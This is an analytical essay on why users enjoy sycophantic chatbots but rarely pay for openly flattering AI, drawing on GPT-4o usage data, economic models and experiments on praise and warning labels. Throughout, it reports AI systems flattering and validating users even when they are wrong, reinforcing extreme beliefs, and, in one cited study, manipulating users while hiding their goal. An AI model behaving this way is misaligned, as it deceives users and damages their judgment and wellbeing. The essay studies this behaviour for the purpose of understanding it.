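The table includes the row with 35 million because some subscribers may not have had access. Muppidi reports in *OpenAI Sees $8 ChatGPT Driving Consumer Subscribers to 122 Million This Year* that OpenAI expected its cheaper plan to bring in most of its new subscribers in 2026. OpenAI also rounded its figure to 0.1%, so the actual figure could be anywhere from 0.05% to 0.15%, and the 1.8% could be anywhere from 0.9% to 2.7%.

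A reasonable estimate is that between one in 400 and one in 40 of the people who could choose GPT-4o did so on a given day. More must have used it occasionally. This is a small share of customers but still a significant number of people. Even 129,000 people paying $20 a month would spend about $31 million a year on subscriptions, though those subscriptions also include the newer models.

Estimates of attachment also suggest a small minority. Altman told reporters in August 2025 that "way under" 1% of users had unhealthy relationships with ChatGPT, according to Roytburg. Later that year, OpenAI examined a sample of conversations and found possible signs of heightened emotional attachment in 0.15% of users, Hill and Valentino-DeVries report. These users may not be the ones who chose GPT-4o, and people can enjoy flattery without becoming attached to the chatbot.

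### Does the 0.1% figure measure demand for flattery?

Even the corrected figure probably underestimates how many people liked GPT-4o's manner, because most people use the default model. After the protest, subscribers could get the old models through a setting, which Turley described as being for a "vocal minority of power users". Before GPT-5, GPT-4o was itself the default, and the software developer Simon Willison notes that many people stuck with it for that reason, though OpenAI offered more capable models in the same menu. GPT-4o's usage before and after August 2025 therefore does not show whether people liked it.

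Choosing GPT-4o also meant giving up a better model, and Conlon and Schwardmann's participants had cared more about the model than about its sycophancy. A subscriber in January 2026 who preferred GPT-4o's personality might still have chosen GPT-5.2 because she needed to fix a spreadsheet. A fair test of her preference would have offered her two models that differed only in personality.

She might not even have got the model she chose. Wu recounts that from September 2025, ChatGPT could switch to a different model when a conversation turned sensitive or emotional, whichever model the user had selected. People were most likely to want GPT-4o in those conversations, so the switching made it less useful to them, and some may have given up on it for that reason.

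The newer models had also become warmer by then, so people who had wanted GPT-4o in August may have found GPT-5.2 friendly enough in January. In that case, the fall in GPT-4o's use shows that OpenAI had met part of the demand, not that the demand had disappeared. But the remaining GPT-4o users told Fortune that GPT-5.2 was no substitute, partly because OpenAI had added safeguards that discouraged the kind of relationship they had with GPT-4o.

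On the other hand, the figure includes many people who were not looking for flattery. Some used GPT-4o for creative work, and some had spent months learning how to get good results from it. Others may have chosen it just because they had fought to get it back. Nobody has published a breakdown of why its last users chose it, so it is unknown whether this error is larger or smaller than the errors in the other direction. The GPT-4o of January 2026 was also not HH, the version that told everybody they were geniuses, so the figure doesn't show how many people would have chosen HH.

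The figure does rule out that a large share of paying customers wanted GPT-4o enough to look for it in the settings and accept a weaker model. Subscription numbers suggest the same. OpenAI reported that January and February 2026, when it announced and carried out the retirement, were on track to bring in more new subscribers than any previous months. That count does not subtract cancellations, but if GPT-4o's admirers left, others more than replaced them.

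The loss mattered a great deal to those who stayed loyal. Posts with the hashtag peaked around the retirement in February, at a higher level than in August. In May, #Keep4o Community's *On the impact of removal, the failure of replacements* (2026) was still asking OpenAI to restore the model for paying users or sell access to it as an add-on. The page cites an analysis of 61,846 posts, the same number as in Wu's study, so it is not separate evidence of how widespread the feeling was. A separately priced GPT-4o would be a much better test of demand than the 0.1% figure, because people would have to pay for that particular model.

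It would still not quite test demand for open flattery. GPT-4o had a reputation for pleasing people by then, but OpenAI had never sold it as a flatterer, and its admirers did not think of it as one. "Every model can say, 'I love you.' But most are just saying it," one of them wrote in a post that Fortune quoted. The admirer believed GPT-4o was different because it understood.

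## Why might people enjoy agreement but not buy open flattery?

GPT-4o's admirers valued its approval because they thought it meant something. They might have valued it less if OpenAI had announced that the model would approve of anyone. Economists offer three reasons people value agreement and praise: agreement makes an adviser look competent, praise is evidence that one's work is good, and both help people think well of themselves. All three require the user to believe that the chatbot could have said something else. A rival theory is that people just enjoy hearing their own views, in which case flattery should sell even when it is labeled as flattery. Experiments on praise that people know to be empty support this theory more than one might expect.

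### Agreement makes an adviser look competent

In *Media Bias and Reputation*, Gentzkow and Shapiro (2005) try to explain why newspapers slant their reports. Readers often can't check a story, so they judge it partly by whether it fits what they already believe. If a story seems very unlikely, the best explanation may be that the newspaper got it wrong. A newspaper that wants a reputation for accuracy therefore has a reason to slant its stories towards its readers' beliefs. Chicago Booth's *Spin Cycle* points out that this can happen even if readers have no desire for confirmation.

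The same reasoning applies to chatbots. Suppose Marta, the would-be baker, is 80% sure that she needs a permit to put tables on the pavement. She asks an adviser she knows nothing about. Half of all advisers are good and answer such yes-or-no questions correctly 90% of the time. The other half are bad and are right 50% of the time.

A good adviser agrees with Marta when both of them are right (0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72) or both are wrong (0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02), which adds up to 74% of the time. A bad adviser agrees with her half the time. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives the chance that her adviser is a good one:

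after agreement: 0.74 ÷ (0.74 + 0.50) ≈ 60%

after disagreement: 0.26 ÷ (0.26 + 0.50) ≈ 34%

Marta only wants the right answer, but it is still sensible for her to prefer the adviser who agrees with her. Disagreement shouldn't change her mind, because the adviser who contradicted her may well be a bad one. She would still be 63% sure she was right.

The effect depends on how confident she was to begin with.

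| How sure Marta is beforehand | Chance the adviser is good, after agreement | Chance the adviser is good, after disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 80% | 60% | 34% |
| 95% | 63% | 22% |

When a person has a view, disagreeing with it hurts an adviser's reputation more than agreeing helps. This may partly explain why Naveed and Fain's participants trusted the objective chatbot less than the default but did not place extra trust in the versions that agreed with them more.

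Marta would judge the adviser differently if she could find out who was right. If she learns that the adviser's answer was correct, the chance that the adviser is a good one rises to 64%, and if she learns that it was wrong, the chance falls to 17%, whatever she believed at first. Gentzkow and Shapiro therefore predict less bias when consumers get independent evidence of the truth. According to a summary quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Jesse Shapiro on media bias* (2006), bias should also be worse when the outcome takes a long time to emerge. So sycophancy should win a chatbot more trust in advice about a marriage than in computer code, which the user can test by running it. Nobody seems to have tested this prediction directly. It fits the Chatbot Arena votes, where voters leaned most towards agreement on moral and interpersonal questions, but those voters may simply have wanted comfort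 on personal matters.

There is better evidence that people mistake agreement for objectivity. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (2025), by Steve Rathje and colleagues, reports three experiments with 3,285 people. Hedrih describes the designs in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (2026). In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans talked to GPT-4o. Some discussed gun control with a version that had no special instructions, some with one that validated their views, and some with one that questioned them. A control group talked about dogs and cats. The second experiment used GPT-5 and covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

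Participants preferred the sycophantic chatbots to the disagreeable ones, and viewed the sycophantic ones as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased. Both kinds had instructions to lean a particular way, so an impartial observer would probably have called both biased. A customer who thinks her agreeable chatbot is impartial has no reason to look for one that flatters her, and some reason to avoid a chatbot sold as flattering.

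Chatbots' style makes it easier to mistake approval for analysis. *AI Chatbots and Trust* (Schneier, 2026) repeats an example from the study by Cheng and colleagues. A user had deceived a girlfriend for two years by pretending to be unemployed, and the model replied that these actions, "while unconventional", seemed to come from a genuine wish to understand the relationship.

The competence theory doesn't explain everything Rathje and colleagues found. In their third experiment, with 1,183 people, some chatbots supplied facts about the topic and others only validated or disagreed. One-sided facts were the main reason people's attitudes became more extreme, but validation was the main reason they enjoyed the conversation. If people liked agreement only as a sign of competence, one would expect facts to have mattered more to their enjoyment, since an adviser who knows things looks more competent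 than one who only agrees.

The theory predicts that flattery loses its advantage when it is open. If Marta knows that her adviser agrees with everyone, then a good adviser and a bad one would both always agree with her, so agreement leaves the chance that hers is good at 50%.

### What automatic praise is worth

Praise loses its value as evidence when a critic praises everything. Suppose half of all business plans are good, and an honest critic praises 90% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones. Out of 100 plans, the critic praises 45 good ones and 10 bad ones. If the critic praises Marta's plan, the chance that it is good rises from 50% to 45 ÷ 55, or about 82%. A critic who praises everything praises 50 good plans and 50 bad ones, so the chance stays at 50%.

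The difference is worth money to someone with a decision to make. Say a good bakery would earn Marta $30,000 and a bad one would lose her $40,000. With no advice, signing the lease would cost her $5,000 on average, so she wouldn't sign. With the honest critic, she signs only if the critic praises her. In 100 such cases, she would gain $30,000 in 45 and lose $40,000 in 10, an average gain of $9,500 across all 100. She should be willing to pay up to $9,500 for the honest critic's opinion and nothing for the opinion of the critic who always praises.

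Suppose she believes the automatic critic is honest. Its praise gives her as much pleasure as an honest critic's, because she thinks her chances are 82%. She also signs the lease every time and loses $5,000 on average. Her pleasure depends on what she believes about the critic, and an accurate label corrects that belief. This would explain why people might enjoy an unlabelled compliment but not buy the same compliment from a seller who describes it truthfully.

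Most chatbots fall between the two critics. If a critic praises 90% of good plans and 50% of bad ones, praise raises the chance that a plan is good from 50% to 64%. So someone who knows that ChatGPT is rather generous can still reasonably be pleased when it praises her plan, though less than if a strict critic had praised it.

This argument applies only to praise as evidence, and a flattering assistant may still do other things well. In a second study by Naveed and Fain, 198 people each wrote two emails, one to a shop that had sent the wrong headphones and one about noisy neighbours. They got feedback at least twice from one of the four versions of the chatbot, then revised their drafts. An AI grader that did not know which version had helped found no significant difference in the quality of the final emails. Someone who wants help with an email may therefore lose little by using a flattering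 assistant, as long as she doesn't rely on it to judge whether the email is good.

### Do users correct for a slant they expect?

People might also enjoy a sycophantic chatbot without being misled by it. In Conlon and Schwardmann's simple model of this, the chatbot has some evidence about the right answer and shifts its message towards the user's leaning. The user subtracts the shift she expects, then combines the result with what she already believed.

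Suppose Marta expects 140 customers a day and her cautious sister expects 60. The chatbot estimates 100 from its evidence, but shifts its answer by 20 toward what each sister expects, telling Marta 120 and her sister 80. If both expect a slant of 20, both work out that the original estimate was 100. If they give that estimate and their own opinion equal weight, Marta ends up at 120 and her sister at 80. The gap between them halves from 80 to 40, even though the chatbot told each of them partly what she wanted to hear.

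| Actual slant | Slant they expect | What Marta and her sister hear | What they believe afterwards | Gap (originally 80) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 120 and 80 | 120 and 80 | 40 |
| 35 | 20 | 135 and 65 | 127.5 and 72.5 | 55 |
| 20 | 0 | 120 and 80 | 130 and 70 | 60 |

In general,

change in the gap = weight on advice × [2 × (actual slant − expected slant) − original gap].

Slant therefore has an effect only when it differs from what people expect. In the second row, the chatbot is more sycophantic than usual, and in the third, the sisters take its words at face value.

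The experiment produced a similar pattern. People who leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together if they talked to the baseline chatbot than if they had no chat. With the extra-sycophantic version, they ended up only 0.03 closer, which is indistinguishable from no change. People who used AI less than once a week, and so had less chance to learn how it behaves, converged less. Conlon and Schwardmann also surveyed 249 researchers, 82.3% of whom had predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would drive people further apart.

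The model implies that a user who can subtract a known slant loses nothing by it, so she has no reason to pay for a franker chatbot or to avoid a sycophantic one. An unpredictable slant does hurt her, because the less sure she is of it, the less weight she can put on the advice. A label that stated the slant precisely would therefore make a sycophantic chatbot more useful, but only if its messages still contained some evidence. Marta can correct a forecast of 120 by subtracting 20, but if the chatbot calls every plan "brilliant", she learns nothing about hers from the word.

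It is also doubtful that people correct for slant as well as the model requires. Conlon and Schwardmann did not ask participants how much slant they expected, and they describe their work on mechanisms as exploratory. Participants might have converged simply because the chatbot told them useful things. In the study by Rathje and colleagues, participants called sycophantic chatbots unbiased, which suggests they were not correcting for slant. Conlon and Schwardmann themselves cite *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), an experiment with 557 people, as evidence that AI can heighten confirmation bias, people's tendency to read new information as support for what they already think.

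Other researchers reached a more worrying conclusion with an equally rational imaginary user. United Nations University's *The Echo Chamber in Your Pocket* describes a model in which a user who updates beliefs perfectly talks to a sycophantic chatbot over many rounds. The user offers a hunch, the chatbot affirms it, and the user returns with a bolder version, which the chatbot also affirms. In the model, even this user can spiral into delusion. The example of Marta and her sister leaves out this feedback between rounds because each of them got only one message.

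Many people may know in general that chatbots flatter and still believe the praise they get. Someone who says in a survey that AI agrees with her too much can still think that her plan is promising.

### Thinking well of oneself

Marta may also want praise for reasons that have nothing to do with her lease. In *Ego Utility, Overconfidence, and Task Choice* (2006), the economist Botond Kőszegi assumes that people get satisfaction from believing they are capable, on top of whatever their ability earns them. Belief utility here means the pleasure of thinking well of oneself, apart from any use the opinion has. It gives people a reason to control what they learn about themselves. Someone who already thinks highly of herself may stop asking for feedback because more could spoil the belief, while someone with a low opinion of herself has a reason to keep asking.

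Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole's *Self-Confidence and Personal Motivation* (2002) adds that people with weak willpower have a practical reason to forget discouraging news, since they are more likely to start and finish a difficult project if they believe they can succeed. But they know that they tend to forget it, which limits how far they can fool themselves. Suppose half of all would-be bakers have had a serious warning about their abilities, and 80% of those have forgotten it. Out of 100 bakers, 90 remember no warning, but only 50 of those 90 never had one. If Marta remembers no warning and knows these odds, she can be only about 56% sure that she never had one.

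A person who orders praise is in a worse position than someone who only suspects that bad news is being withheld, because she asked for it to be withheld. To get belief utility from a compliment, she has to believe it, and her own instruction is a reason not to. Unrequested agreement from an ordinary chatbot doesn't have this problem, and vague requests may avoid it too. Someone who tells a chatbot to "be encouraging" can still think its compliments are sincere, which would be harder after "praise me whatever I write".

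Some evidence fits this account. Rathje and colleagues found that conversations with sycophantic chatbots raised people's belief that they were better than average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. In Naveed and Fain's study of political discussions, people who talked to the objective chatbot were more likely to lose confidence in their opinions than people who talked to the default one. Studies that Conlon and Schwardmann cite also show that people sometimes give more weight to good news about themselves than to bad.

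Christoph Drobner's *Motivated Beliefs and Anticipation of Uncertainty Resolution* (2022) found that people favoured good news about their intelligence when they did not expect to learn the truth, but not when they knew they soon would. If that carries over to chatbots, a would-be novelist should enjoy flattery for longer than a student who is about to get her exam results.

### Or do people simply like to be agreed with?

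Sendhil Mullainathan and Andrei Shleifer's *The Market for News* (2005) assumes something that none of these accounts needs, which is that readers enjoy reports that match their beliefs. The readers also dislike slant for its own sake. A reader's displeasure with a report is

χ × slant² + φ × (report − belief)²,

where χ measures how much she dislikes slant and φ how much she dislikes contradiction. The slant that displeases her least is

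φ ÷ (χ + φ) × (belief − facts).

Suppose a newspaper reader believes a figure is 10, but the true figure is 4. If she dislikes slant and contradiction equally, she would like the paper to report 7. Slant toward her belief pleases her only up to that satiation point, because she likes agreement but also has some regard for the truth.

Readers in this model know how their newspapers slant stories and buy them anyway. That makes this theory easier to tell apart from the others, because the theories make different predictions about what happens when a user learns that a chatbot always agrees.

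| Why agreement pleases | What should happen when the user knows that it is automatic |
|---|---|
| It suggests that the adviser is competent | The appeal disappears |
| It is evidence that one's work or plan is good | The appeal disappears |
| It supports a good opinion of oneself | The appeal shrinks, unless the user can forget or ignore what she knows |
| It is pleasant in itself | Most of the appeal remains |

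### Praise that people knew was empty

An early experiment suggests that people can enjoy praise even when they know it is automatic. In *Silicon sycophants*, Fogg and Nass (1997) had 41 people work on a task with a computer. Some received praise they believed was sincere, some received praise they knew had nothing to do with their performance, and some received neutral feedback. Compared with the neutral group, people who knew the praise was automatic felt better, thought more highly of the interaction and the computer, and said they had performed better. Their answers were similar to those of people who thought the praise was sincere.

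According to the reasoning about critics, the automatic praise should not have changed these people's view of their own performance. Perhaps praise improved their mood, and their mood influenced every rating they gave. Or perhaps people react to a compliment out of habit before they consider where it came from. In either case, people can enjoy praise they know is empty.

The study had about 14 people in each group, though, so it could reliably detect only very large effects, and small studies that do find an effect tend to exaggerate it. It could easily have missed a moderate difference between sincere and automatic praise, so its failure to find one means little. Computers that complimented people were also a novelty in 1997. On the other hand, a modern chatbot can praise particular details of someone's work, which is probably more persuasive than anything Fogg and Nass's computer could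 produce.

Elaine Chan and Jaideep Sengupta tested flattery with an obvious motive in *Insincere Flattery Actually Works* (2010), which their university, the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, summarises in detail (hereafter HKUST (2010)). Participants read a leaflet from a department store that complimented them on their fashion sense. The store couldn't know how they dressed, and it plainly wanted to sell them clothes. Some participants had only five seconds to answer each question about the store, while others had as long as they liked. Those who had to answer quickly rated the store much more favourably and thought it more sincere. Chan and Sengupta conclude that people correct their opinion of a flatterer when they stop to think, but that their first, favourable reaction remains alongside the correction.

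In another experiment, people chose between a coupon for the flattering store and one for a store whose leaflet contained no flattery. Of those who chose immediately, 54% took the flattering store's coupon, compared with 80% of those who came back three days later. By then, presumably, they remembered the store more easily than their reasons for distrusting it.

These numbers could explain much of why people enjoy agreement from chatbots but don't buy open flattery. Someone deciding whether to buy an openly flattering chatbot knows about the flattery when she chooses, like the people who chose a coupon immediately, so it gives the seller almost no advantage. Someone who already has a sycophantic chatbot gets the compliments first and has days to forget any doubts about them. Flattery would then work best on people who never had to choose it. Recognizing flattery removed most of its appeal,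 but even the people who chose immediately did not avoid the flattering store.

The coupon result calls for some caution. HKUST mentions 55 students in one of the studies. If the coupon experiment was about that size, the difference between 54% and 80% was only just large enough to be unlikely by chance. The coupons were also free, and a single leaflet is not much like months of compliments from a chatbot.

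Chan and Sengupta also tested whether self-image is behind the effect. Before reading the leaflet, some participants did an exercise that made them feel good about themselves, such as writing about one of their good qualities. The flattery then had no effect on their quick reactions to the store. So people may respond to empty praise mainly when they need it, which supports the self-image theory over the idea that agreement is pleasant in itself. It also fits Noshin and colleagues' finding that many Reddit users who defended ChatGPT's validation had low self-esteem or few other people to turn to.

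Another possible reason people who would enjoy open flattery don't buy it is that they wrongly expect it not to work on them. Most people think they can spot insincere compliments, as Scientific American notes in an article about Chan and Sengupta's study, and they might assume that this makes them immune. This is a guess, since neither pair of researchers asked participants to predict their own reactions. If it is right, low sales understate how much pleasure the product would give.

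### What happens when a chatbot carries a label

*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence. In the study, 2,610 people discussed a real conflict with the same kind of sycophantic GPT-4o that Cheng and colleagues had used. Only the banner above the chat differed between groups. One group saw no banner. A second saw "This chatbot is AI, not human", which had no detectable effect on any outcome.

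A third group saw a banner that added a warning about sycophancy: "It may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong." The fourth group's banner also said that this had harmed people's relationships and well-being. The table shows the effects (*d*) of these two warnings compared with no banner.

| What people rated | Warning about sycophancy | Warning about sycophancy and its harms |
|---|---|---|
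| Trust in the chatbot's morals | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in its performance | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Its objectivity | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Likelihood of using it again | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Feeling understood, validated and cared for | no clear effect | no clear effect |
| Belief that they had been in the right | −0.08 (no clear effect) | −0.09 (no clear effect) |

The labels reduced trust and people's interest in coming back, as the competence theory predicts, but only slightly. A *d* of −0.15 means that roughly 44% of people who saw the warning were keener to return than the average person who didn't, compared with 50% if the warning had no effect. On a seven-point scale with a typical spread of about 1.7 points, the drop would be about a quarter of a point. In the live chat by Cheng and colleagues, people rated their likelihood of returning to a similar sycophantic chatbot 0.61 points higher than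 to a disapproving one. On these rough figures, the label removed less than half of that advantage.

People who saw the warnings also felt just as understood and validated, and were just as sure that they had been in the right. This repeats Fogg and Nass's result with far more people and a modern chatbot. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that labels affect what people think of the chatbot when they reflect on it, while sycophancy may work through how the conversation makes them feel. They also cite Marvel and Ju's study of political discussions, in which warnings failed to prevent overconfidence.

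However, the banner was much weaker than an honest advertisement for a flatterer would be. It said the chatbot "may" agree with people who are wrong, and most people probably didn't think they were wrong. Ibrahim and colleagues make a similar point with the third-person effect, in which people accept that a bias applies to others but doubt that it applies to them. A banner that said "this chatbot has instructions to take your side" would have been harder to dismiss.

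Blunter disclosures have had larger effects in experiments on manipulation. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), some of the people who talked to a manipulative chatbot saw disclosures of its manipulation. They changed their beliefs less than the others did and rated the chatbot's good intentions lower, at 3.51 on average compared with 5.02 (*d* = −0.84). That gap is more than four times as large as any effect of the sycophancy warnings. They had less trust in how the chatbot used its competence, but did not necessarily think it less competent.

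*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) compared a vague label with a specific one on a chatbot that was trying to change British participants' minds. Some participants saw a card that labelled it as AI-generated. Others saw a card that also quoted its instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its goal. Disclosing its intent this way made the chatbot less persuasive.

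An App Store page that promises praise regardless of merit resembles those quoted instructions more than a banner that says "may", so it might reduce the appeal of flattery much more than Ibrahim and colleagues' warnings did. But people who discover a hidden attempt to manipulate them have reason to feel cheated, whereas someone who knowingly buys a flattering AI may find its praise empty without resenting it.

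None of these experiments let people choose between an honest chatbot and one labelled as a flatterer. Ibrahim and colleagues paid participants to talk to a chatbot and gave them no alternative. To separate the theories, researchers could let people choose between an ordinary chatbot and a sycophantic one, describing the sycophantic one to some as an impartial adviser and to others as a flatterer. Everyone would choose again after a month of use. If people avoid the labelled flatterer at first but those who try it keep it, the label is mainly a barrier to buying. If they try it and give it up, they probably wanted the praise to mean something.

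## Does anyone sell something close to an openly flattering chatbot?

Nobody has run that experiment, but products on sale provide some of the same evidence. Many firms sell warmth, affection or applause, but very few promise praise or agreement regardless of merit. The clearest case of people paying for open flattery comes from China in 2019, where they paid for it from other people, not chatbots.

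### ChatGPT's personality settings

ChatGPT has a default style and six alternatives: Professional, Friendly, Candid, Quirky, Efficient and Cynical. In December 2025 OpenAI added controls that set warmth, enthusiasm and emoji use to "More", "Less" or "Default", according to Çıtak's *OpenAI gives users a mixing board for AI personality* (2025). OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT* says the controls let people "adjust the vibe" without changing ChatGPT's capabilities.

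None of these settings offers agreement. OpenAI recommends Friendly to people who want a sounding board, but says the setting will also point out trade-offs. In one of the company's examples, someone asks whether they are overthinking a message that has gone unanswered for an hour. Friendly answers "Probably", then adds that overthinking is not a moral failing. The default style is gentler and begins by saying it is "totally normal to start spiraling". OpenAI chose these examples to advertise the settings, so they are better evidence of what the company wants to sell than of how ChatGPT behaves.

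OpenAI's list includes a style that teases the user and a blunt style, but none that admires the user. Perhaps more people want sarcasm than admiration, since sarcasm can be funny. Or perhaps OpenAI did not want to sell an "Admiring" style after its trouble with flattery in April 2025.

ChatGPT users who set both warmth and enthusiasm to "More" are probably the closest it has to customers for open flattery, though they may want a cheerful tone without false compliments. OpenAI must know how many people choose "More" and how many choose "Less", but it does not seem to have published either number.

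The best available figure comes from a UK survey of 2,002 adults in December 2025, reported in *Large Language Models in the UK* (Enock and Margetts, 2026). Of those who used a chatbot at least once a week, 74.8% said they did not change its tone settings. At most a quarter did, including some who were unsure and others who may have wanted a more formal or more cynical chatbot. The respondents came from Prolific and were probably more comfortable with technology than the public, so the true share who change the tone is likely to be lower. Few people therefore look for a friendlier chatbot in the settings, although many may not know the settings exist.

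### Companion apps

Companion apps sell an AI friend, partner or fictional character. Replika has long advertised its companion as always on the user's side. That is closer to a promise of agreement than anything in ChatGPT's settings, though a companion can be on someone's side and still tell them they are wrong. Character.AI offers thousands of characters that users have treated as friends, therapists and lovers.

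Many people have tried companion apps, but far fewer use them regularly. In Enock and Margetts's survey, 20.2% had used an AI companion, nearly a third of them only once or twice. About 9% of the whole sample used one every week, compared with 68% who used a chatbot of any kind that often. Of those weekly chatbot users, 31%, or about 21% of the sample, turned to chatbots for personal and emotional support at least occasionally. Many people who want comfort from an AI therefore seem to get it without a companion app.

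Pew Research Center's *Americans report using ChatGPT far more than other chatbots* (2026) reports similar results. In February 2026, 3% of American adults said they used Character.AI, compared with 44% for ChatGPT. The survey excluded people under 18, and teenagers were an important part of Character.AI's audience.

People who keep using companion apps can become very attached to them. *When Nobody Around Is Real* (Yu, Wu and Lan, 2026) cites research in which Replika users felt closer to their AI companion than to their closest human friends. It also cites studies that found such apps less effective than expected. Neither result shows how much of the attachment depends on praise.

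### What Character.AI's bankruptcy shows

Character.AI, which investors once valued at over $1 billion, filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. On 2 December it announced a winning bid of over $32 million for its platform (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). The cash part of the bid is $24.7 million, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney agreed to pay another $20 million, mainly for a licence to some of the company's technology and other intellectual property. As of early December, both deals still needed court approval.

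Character.AI's bankruptcy does not prove that few people want an affectionate chatbot. The company also faced lawsuits and government investigations over harm to children, and a firm can have millions of users without earning enough to cover its costs. State attorneys general said Character.AI had more than 21 million American accounts, including 2.1 million belonging to minors, according to Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*.

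The auction suggests the business was still worth something. Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC won with a bid more than three times the $10 million it had offered in November, and there is a backup bidder if the deal falls through. The buyer intends to keep the service running, but without the accounts of under-18s.

On the other hand, $32 million is less than $2 for each of the roughly 19 million adult American accounts. Either the bidders expected to earn little from a typical account or they were worried about the legal risk. Many of the accounts are probably inactive, since Pew's 3% would be about 8 million adults, fewer than half the number of accounts.

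Even if Character.AI had thrived, that would have been weak evidence of demand for flattery, because companion apps mostly sell companionship and stories. A user talking to a fictional villain may want him to be rude, and one talking to an AI girlfriend may want affection, jealousy or an argument. Flattery may make the companionship more pleasant, but customers do not buy it separately.

### Chatbots that take a political side

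A chatbot could also sell agreement by sharing its customers' politics. Elon Musk has promoted Grok as a truth-seeking alternative to chatbots he considers "woke". In Pew's survey, 8% of American adults used Grok, compared with 6% who used Claude and far more who used ChatGPT. But Grok is built into the social network X, so many of its users may have chosen it for convenience rather than its politics.

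A politically congenial chatbot flatters differently from a sycophantic one. A sycophantic chatbot may agree with a socialist about rent control and then agree with a libertarian who holds the opposite view. A chatbot built to support one party's views would have to contradict one of them, and it would also contradict its own customers whenever they departed from those views. It sells membership of a group and the assurance that the group is right.

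The seller has good reason to present this slant as truth, and a customer who shares it may believe the claim. Rathje and colleagues found that people tend to see chatbots that validate their views as unbiased.

There might be unmet demand for such products if people on one side of politics distrusted ordinary chatbots. Enock and Margetts found no sign of this among right-wing respondents in Britain, who were slightly more likely than left-wing ones to trust chatbots for information about elections. American politics may be different, and people can trust a chatbot's facts and still dislike its opinions.

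### SocialAI, where users choose their fans

SocialAI, which the developer Michael Sayman released in September 2024, comes closer to letting people request praise. It looks like X, but the user is the only human on it, and AI followers reply at once to her posts. Xataka On counted 32 types of follower, including fans, trolls and intellectuals. The App Store's *SocialAI* page recommends the app for "simply feeling heard" and states that all the followers are simulated, so users who choose fans can tell that they did not earn them.

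Sayman says that most people don't pick the fans, even though they can have as much applause as they like. He told an interviewer that users were "actually selecting the debater, the contrarian, the realist", according to EnterpriseAM. He also says in Utterback's *I tried the "social media" app where everyone has 1 million followers* that people most commonly use the app to have their views challenged.

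But Sayman has published no figures, and he was answering critics who thought his app unhealthy. The app's description promises that users will feel "like you're the main character", which appeals more to vanity than to a love of debate. The app also limited which followers users could choose. According to PC Gamer, new users could have supporters, fans, critics and pessimists immediately, but had to recruit five other people before they could have trolls or haters. Since Sayman offered haters as a reward, he presumably thinks that some people want them, if only for fun.

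Yu and colleagues found that even SocialAI followers with critical personalities tended to affirm the user. They had asked 20 people who had never used SocialAI to use it every day for a week and keep a diary. One participant chose new types of follower in the hope of "something different", got much the same replies, and felt she had wasted her time.

The diaries describe early pleasure followed by fatigue. One man wrote that all the replies made him feel like a celebrity, but he lost interest in talking to the agents because they "only agree with me". Yu and colleagues counted 75 mentions of good experiences, such as feeling supported or popular, and 148 of bad ones, 80 of which were about replies being too alike.

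This is some evidence that people tire of unlimited agreement. However, "too alike" covered wording and speed as well as opinion, so repetition alone could have bored the participants. They were also recruits who had not sought out the app, and they received a $10 gift card. People who download SocialAI because they want fans might enjoy them for longer.

Few people seem to have downloaded SocialAI. AppGoblin's *SocialAI* page estimates 25,400 installs and 1,600 monthly users, with new installs declining. Its average rating is 4.12 out of 5. The last listed update was on 28 September 2024, the month the app was released, so it may have faded because its developer stopped improving it. An online commenter quoted by Yu and colleagues thought that people who wanted only encouragement would not care who it came from. The app's small audience suggests that most people do care, or that they can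 get enough encouragement elsewhere.

### Affirmations, compliments and roasts

Daily-affirmation apps send people encouraging sentences such as "I am capable". These sentences are similar for everyone and aren't based on the user's work, so she can hardly take one as a judgment of her business plan. She may still find it useful as a reminder or a ritual. Demand for affirmations is therefore weak evidence about whether people would pay for false judgments.

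Apps such as Flatter AI come closer to an openly flattering chatbot because they respond to the individual, but their few ratings suggest that they are much less popular than even SocialAI.

People can also make an ordinary chatbot flatter them by giving it instructions. *I wanted it to feel more personal* reports a survey of 169 people in Britain and the United States who had customized a chatbot in a lasting way. Of the 1,071 people who answered the screening question, only about 20% clearly said they had done this.

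The researchers sorted their reasons into seven groups, none of them for praise or agreement. The most common reason was to make the chatbot more useful (83%), followed by emotional support or companionship (40%), and 19% wanted the chatbot to challenge them more. One person asked for a chatbot that would be "harsh on me when I wasn't getting all my tasks done".

The researchers warn that these percentages are rough, and some of the people who wanted support asked for reassurance, which could easily include flattery. But any who wanted praise mostly described it as something else, unlike the people who wanted criticism, who said so plainly.

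Some people also ask chatbots to "roast" them (insult them for fun). Nobody seems to have counted how many people use chatbots built to roast or chatbots built to praise. A roast may be easier to sell, because asking for one doesn't make a person look vain. Outrageous insults and compliments are both obvious exaggerations that people can enjoy without believing.

### China's paid praise groups

In March 2019, people in China began paying strangers to flatter them in *kuakua* groups, from the word for "to praise", on the messaging service WeChat. Sellers on the shopping site Taobao added paying customers to a group for a few minutes and then removed them. Many other groups were free, and students ran them for one another.

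These groups were openly flattering. One had the rule "Only praise is allowed here" (Yao, 2019, *Young people revel in stress-busting praise*). When a student wrote that he did not know how to revise his paper, somebody replied that it must already be perfect. Another person apparently posted only a troll-face emoji, which the group found "enchanting" (TechNode, 2019).

Some of the prices were surprisingly high.

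| Who reported the price | What the customer got | Price | Price per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yao | 20 minutes from a group of friends | 10 yuan | 0.5 yuan |
| South China Morning Post's *Having a bad day?* | 5 minutes from the most popular of at least a dozen sellers | 50 yuan | 10 yuan |
| TechNode | 5 minutes from humanities students at leading universities | 80 yuan | 16 yuan |
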